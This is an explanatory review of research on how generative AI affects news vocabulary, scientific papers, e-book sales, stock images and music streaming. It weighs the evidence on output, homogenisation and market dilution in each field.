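AI's vocabulary may also be spreading in news. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) gave GPT-4.1-mini the first halves of up to 100,000 pre-ChatGPT news sentences in each language and asked it to finish them. Juzek then compared its endings with the real ones to find the words it overuses. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the real ones. Verbs with that meaning were among the overused words in 24 of the 34 languages.

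Between 2020–21 and 2023–24, the 20 words the model most overuses in each language became 15% more common in the news on average. Comparison words, which the model and people use about equally, became 4.5% less common. The overused words became more common in 26 languages, including by 89% in Romanian and 26% in English, and less common in eight, including by 33% in Persian and 30% in Japanese.

The collection draws on a changing mix of news sites, and Juzek had no information to correct for this. If a change of sources can make the words AI overuses 30% rarer in Japanese, it can also make them more common in Romanian, so the rises may not all be due to AI. Some of the words were already becoming slightly more common before ChatGPT, although the rise sped up afterwards.

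The increased use of a few words is also weak evidence that writing is becoming more uniform. Twenty words can become 15% more common without readers finding the news more uniform. Juzek does not claim that languages are already growing more similar, and cites a study of English news that found more AI-style vocabulary but no clear evidence of homogenisation.

### More papers, and more alike

Scientific papers are easier to study than most writing, because databases record who published what and when. A study of more than 400,000 papers in Web of Science, a database of journal articles, found that after ChatGPT's release, researchers published more papers each, and the papers became more alike. It is hard to tell how much AI contributed to either change.

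False alarms from AI detectors can make AI appear to increase researchers' output. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) followed 168,553 authors who post preprints. After a detector first flagged one of their papers as AI-assisted, authors posted between 36% and 60% more papers, depending on the website. But suppose a biologist publishes nothing in 2022 and four papers in 2024, all without AI. A detector can only wrongly flag her in 2024, so if it does, she appears to take up AI just as her output rises. In simulations described in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), this method produced similar increases even though AI had no effect.

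Researchers also share the credit for papers more than they used to. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) found that, across 17 million papers, output per author falls once each paper's credit is split among its authors.

The evidence on sameness has a different weakness, because papers may have been growing more alike even without AI. *More of the same* (2026) found that papers in two databases became more similar, with the largest increase when scientists were taking up AI. It suggests that AI sped up an older trend.

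Records from CHI, a large conference on how people use computers, show how a before-and-after comparison can go wrong. *How Did Writing Change At CHI* (2026) measured the share of four-word phrases that appear in more than one paper:

| CHI papers from | Share of four-word phrases that papers have in common |
|---|---|
| 2009 to 2020, average | 0.39% |
| 2021 | 0.42% |
| 2022 | 0.44% |
| 2023 | 0.43% |
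| 2024 | 0.43% |
| 2025 | 0.45% |
| 2026 | 0.39% |

The 2024 papers were the first whose authors could have used ChatGPT. Shared phrases were about an eighth more common in 2024 and 2025 than in the years up to 2020. That increase is weak evidence that AI made papers more alike, because it began in 2021 and vanished in 2026, when AI use was probably at its highest. Boilerplate can also distort the comparison, since the most widely shared phrases of 2020 came from a copyright notice that few papers had carried the year before.

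A before-and-after comparison counts every change after 2022 as an effect of AI, including changes caused by new authors, new topics, new rules and the end of the pandemic. Knowing the earlier trend helps, as in Sourati and colleagues' study, but the trend might have changed even without AI.

*Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing* (2025) found that the styles of researchers who used GPT became more alike after ChatGPT's release, especially among men and non-native English speakers, while those of non-users changed less. The comparison with non-users makes this more convincing than a before-and-after comparison alone. However, researchers who take up AI may differ from those who don't, and people who avoid AI still read papers written with it and may pick up its habits.

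AI may also broaden the range of sources that individual papers cite. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* found that researchers cited 12% more books after they started using AI, and that their references were slightly more recent. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) links AI-assisted writing in 69,209 health informatics papers to broader citation and to authors from more parts of the world. If AI helps more people publish in English, it could add perspectives to science even as it makes the prose more uniform.

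The range of topics could still shrink. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* reports on a Nature study of 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but AI use was associated with a 4.6% fall in the range of topics studied. Much of this evidence concerns older AI tools, such as programs that find patterns in data. These tools work best where data are plentiful, which may draw scientists towards the same questions. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* (2024), an earlier version of the study, describes its evidence on language models as preliminary.

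## Books, images and music on sale since generative AI

Records from online shops and streaming services show what people choose when AI work is on sale alongside other work, which laboratory experiments can't show. AI has added enormous numbers of books, images and songs. Buyers ignore most of them, but the rest have begun to compete with work made without AI.

### Three times as many new e-books

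Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, counted the new English-language e-books on Amazon, which has over two-thirds of the world market. About 100,000 came out each month from 2020 to the middle of 2022, and more than 300,000 a month in late 2025. The fastest growth was mostly in non-fiction. The busiest month of 2025 had nine times as many new travel books as the busiest month of 2022, but only 1.3 times as many books classed as literature and fiction.

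Reimers and Waldfogel ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books through Pangram's detector to find out how many contained AI text. The share was close to zero until the end of 2022, then reached 30% during 2023, 45% during 2024 and more than 60% during 2025. The 2025 share is close to the two-thirds we would expect if people kept writing as many books as before and AI accounted for the extra 200,000 books out of 300,000.

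Sales figures for all these books aren't public, so Reimers and Waldfogel used the number of reader ratings to estimate readership. Ratings track sales closely, and they adjusted them for how long each book had been out. Books with AI text got about 61% fewer ratings than other books from the same category and month, and their average score was 0.2 stars lower. The gap in readership narrowed between 2023 and 2025.

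Most of the gap comes from differences in which authors use AI. More than 40% of the books by authors who started after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10% of those by established authors. Among established authors, the less successful ones used it more. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, just over a third of the gap remained. This may be because AI makes a book less appealing, or because authors use it for books they care less about.

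Average readership fell, but the number of moderately popular books rose. An invented category shows how both can happen:

| New books in one month | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books by people | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Those that find 100 readers | 100 | 100 |
| Books with AI text | 0 | 2,000 |
| Those that find 100 readers | 0 | 40 |
| **Share of all books that find 100 readers** | **10%** | **4.7%** |
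| **Number that find 100 readers** | **100** | **140** |

The average book is worse than before, but readers who can find the good ones have more to choose from. In the data, the large increase in releases made no detectable difference to the popularity of a category's top 200 books of the month. Books in the middle of the market, ranked below the top 200, had more readers than books at the same rank used to have.

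### How much readers gained

Economists measure a buyer's benefit as consumer surplus, the most she would have paid minus what she did pay. Reimers and Waldfogel inferred how appealing each book was from how many people chose it. They then calculated how much worse off readers would be without the books that contain AI text, which depends on what readers would do instead.

Their results imply that about 12 of every 100 copies readers chose from the new books of 2025 contained AI text. Without those 12, readers would replace about 5 with books by people and go without the other 7, so total reading would fall from 100 to 93. In this model, benefit is almost exactly proportional to total reading, so AI raised the benefit by 7/93, or just over 7%. By the same method, the gain was 0.4% in 2023 and 3.3% in 2024.

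The replacement rate comes from the researchers' earlier work on books, and the result depends heavily on it:

| AI copies, out of 12, that readers would replace with books by people | Gain to readers in 2025 |
|---|---|
| About 3 | 9.8% |
| About 5 (main estimate) | 7.2% |
| About 9 | 3.2% |

This method can't show that AI books left readers worse off, because the model assumes a longer list of books is always at least as good as a shorter one, but sorting through 300,000 new books a month takes time. The economics blog Conversable Economist calls the wider choice a modest gain if readers can easily ignore the poor books. The model also treats every pair of books as equally different, so a hundred romances with the same plot count as a hundred separate options. If AI novels are as alike as AI stories were in laboratory tests, the 7% estimate is probably too high.

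The estimate has changed a lot since the paper first appeared:

| Version | Comparison | Gain to readers |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Books from before and after AI, in the long run | 25% to 50% |
| Official summary, May 2026 | Books from before and after AI, at actual release rates | About 5% |
| May 2026 revision | Books of 2025, with and without those containing AI text | 7% |
| Latest revision | AI books' contribution | "only modestly" |

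The National Bureau of Economic Research, which published the paper, adds in its plain-language summary, *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), that readers would have lost 13% if the number of books had stayed the same while quality fell, and that they would gain about 10% at the peak release rate. The abstract of the newest version, Reimers and Waldfogel's *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), replaces the 7% with "only modestly". The new title also replaces "Quality" with "Usage", which better describes what ratings measure. The gain is probably positive but small, far below the quarter to a half that Reimers and Waldfogel first suggested.

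### Do AI books take sales from other authors?

Reimers and Waldfogel found no sign that AI was driving authors out. In eight narrow categories, such as world history and romantasy, authors who had published before 2023 released more books from 2024 onwards. According to the newest abstract, they also kept up their output of books written without AI.

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, reached a gloomier conclusion from 14,419 genre-fiction e-books that Amazon released between January 2023 and March 2026. Nearly all were self-published, and about 60% were romances. The researchers ran the full text of each book through Pangram and matched each book to its daily sales. None of the books came with a disclosure of whether it contained AI text.

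| Share of the text that Pangram flagged | Share of books | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

Books with more than 25% AI text had a smaller share of sales than of titles, and made up only 10% of the top-selling 5% of books. But their share of quarterly sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in spring 2026, and the most successful one earned $643,000 in a year. Among authors who kept publishing such books after their first, about three-quarters released more books per month than before.

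Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that the flood of new books dilutes the market, leaving less money for each book. Their main comparison is weak evidence of this. The number of books selling in a quarter grew 19-fold over the period while revenue grew 9-fold, but the study includes only books released since January 2023, so it began with almost none. The number of books on sale would have multiplied even without AI, and revenue would probably have grown more slowly because books tend to sell most when they are new.

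A better comparison uses each book's revenue from pre-orders and its first 90 days on sale. Among books without AI text, revenue per selling book was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in seven of eight genres. It rose by 35% in the eighth, fantasy and horror, where AI text appeared latest and was least common. We would expect this pattern if AI books were diluting the market for other books. However, revenue per book rose in 2024, when the number of AI books was already growing, and fantasy may have done well for reasons unrelated to AI.

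The two studies conflict less than they seem to. An author who writes three books a year instead of two, and earns less from each, counts as growth in the first study and as a loss in the second. Reimers and Waldfogel's calculation of readers' benefit also assumes some lost sales. In that calculation, readers would have chosen about 93 copies of books by people without AI, instead of 88, so other authors lost about 5% of their readers. The studies also cover different books, because Chakrabarty and colleagues left out any book that never ranked among Amazon's top 1.5 million, which probably removed a lot of unread AI books.

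A large publisher supplied the sales data for the second study, and publishers have an interest in evidence that AI harms authors. In a lawsuit over Meta's use of books to train AI, a judge suggested that proof of dilution could decide such cases. AI has probably reduced what other authors of genre fiction earn per book, but the size of the loss is uncertain.

### Stock images

The evidence that AI displaces human work is stronger for stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses and journalists license. In December 2022 one of the largest marketplaces started accepting AI images if sellers labelled them, but for legal reasons it still banned AI images containing brand names. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, used the searches where this ban applied as the control group for a difference-in-differences study.

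| Effect of allowing AI images | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Sellers active each month | +88% |
| Sellers not using AI | −23% |
| New images each month | +78% |
| Images sold | +39% |
| Variety of images | +28% to +35% |
| Quality of new images | About +2% |

"Quality" here means how well software predicted an image would sell. Part of the rise came from human artists, because the weaker ones left and those who remained made better images on average. Averages can also mislead for books, where average quality can fall even when there is more good work.

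The loss of human artists may be smaller than 23%. Some of those who faced competition from AI may have switched to pictures of branded products, which would have enlarged the control group and exaggerated the difference.

The rise in variety and the laboratory finding that AI makes work more alike can both be true, because photographs and AI pictures together can be more varied than photographs alone, even if the AI pictures closely resemble each other. The marketplace also checks submissions by hand for originality, and its customers want pictures that nobody has used before. The gain in variety may not last if human artists keep leaving. In small niche categories, AI already accounts for almost all new production.

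Reimers and Waldfogel cite two other studies of images in which human artists produced less. In one, by Kim and colleagues (2026), established creators of anime and manga artwork reduced their output after image generators appeared. Books may differ because readers follow particular authors, while someone who needs a photo of an everyday object rarely cares who took it.

### Music: many uploads, few plays

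On several streaming services, AI tracks make up a third to a half of new uploads but at most a few per cent of listening. According to The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026), their share of daily uploads to Deezer, a French service, grew from about 10% in January 2025 to a peak of more than half in June 2026. These figures cover only fully AI-generated tracks.

| Service | Date | AI share of uploads | AI share of listening |
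|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer | October 2026 | Over 50% on peak days | 1% to 3%, mostly fraudulent |
| Apple Music | April 2026 | More than a third | Under 0.5% |
| Qobuz | September 2026 | – | 0.38% |
| TIDAL | November 2026 | 43% | 96% of AI tracks had no plays in three months |

The Deezer figures come from Wendel (2026), *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, and the Apple Music figures from AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music*. The Qobuz share comes from Hazell (2026), *Qobuz has started tagging AI music*. TIDAL gave its figures when it banned fully AI-generated music and deleted about 27 million tracks, as reported in Hypebot's *TIDAL Figured Out AI Was the Problem* (2026).

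Up to 85% of plays of AI tracks on Deezer in 2025 were fraudulent, typically generated by bots to collect royalties. If that is still true, real people's listening to AI tracks makes up roughly 0.2% to 0.5% of all plays on Deezer, close to the figures for Apple Music and Qobuz.

The low listening share doesn't show that listeners have tried AI music and rejected it. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, and its *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) gives this as the reason for the low share. AI's share of uploads also can't be compared directly with its share of listening, because new uploads compete with decades of older music for plays. AI's share of listening to new music must therefore be higher than its share of all listening. Many songs by unknown musicians get no plays either, so TIDAL's 96% is hard to interpret without the same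 figure for human tracks.

Some AI music reaches people who don't realize it is AI-generated. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. One track in a collection of thousands is a very small share, though, and Deezer's detector may have flagged a few of these tracks by mistake.

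The effect on musicians' pay is still small. Spotify and Apple Music pool subscription money and divide it by share of plays, a system that Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) describes as a concern for artists. If the pool is €1 million and AI tracks get 0.5% of plays, everyone else shares €995,000, a loss of 0.5%, however many unplayed AI tracks are in the catalogue. CISAC, an international body for creators' royalty societies, forecasts that nearly 25% of creators' revenues will be at risk by 2028. For streaming royalties to fall that far, people would have to listen to far more AI music than they do now.

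### What sales can show about staleness

Most of these figures measure popularity, so they can't show whether new work repeats the old. Chakrabarty and colleagues' study is the exception, because it also compared the wording of bestsellers with that of existing books. The researchers looked for rare phrases of five words or more that appear in at most five books in Google's collection and nowhere in a huge sample of the web. One example is "The question circled his mind like a vulture". They then measured how much of each book consisted of such phrases:

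| 200 books of each kind | Share of text made up of rare phrases from existing books |
|---|---|
| Bestsellers with more than 25% AI text | 41.6% |
| Self-published bestsellers without AI text | 37.2% |
| Winners of and nominees for major literary prizes | 19.1% |

The AI bestsellers repeated more of other books' wording than the human ones did, but that difference is small compared with the gap between either group and the prize books. Human-written genre fiction apparently used many familiar phrases too. Among AI bestsellers, those with more borrowed wording also earned more. This suggests that familiar wording sells, although a book can borrow phrases and still have a new plot.

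The scarcity of AI hits is not evidence that AI produces few new ideas. New styles often start with small audiences, and a system that hides AI tracks would hide original ones too. The streaming figures also don't count a song as AI music if a songwriter asks a chatbot for the chorus and then records it herself. If AI is making hit songs more alike, much of its influence could come through musicians who use it this way, and detectors of fully AI-generated music would miss it.

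Lost income may matter more in the long run. Novelists often support themselves with safer work while they write a strange first novel. If they earn less from that work, they may stop writing or stick to what sells, as publishers and studios tend to do when profits fall. Goldberg and Lam also warn that if people make fewer original images, there will be less new material for training future models.

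So far this has happened more clearly in images than in books. Reimers and Waldfogel found that the number of books without AI text and their readership stayed about the same through 2025. But authors often take years to finish a book or to give up writing, so a fall in earnings in 2025 might not reduce the number of new human-written books until much later.
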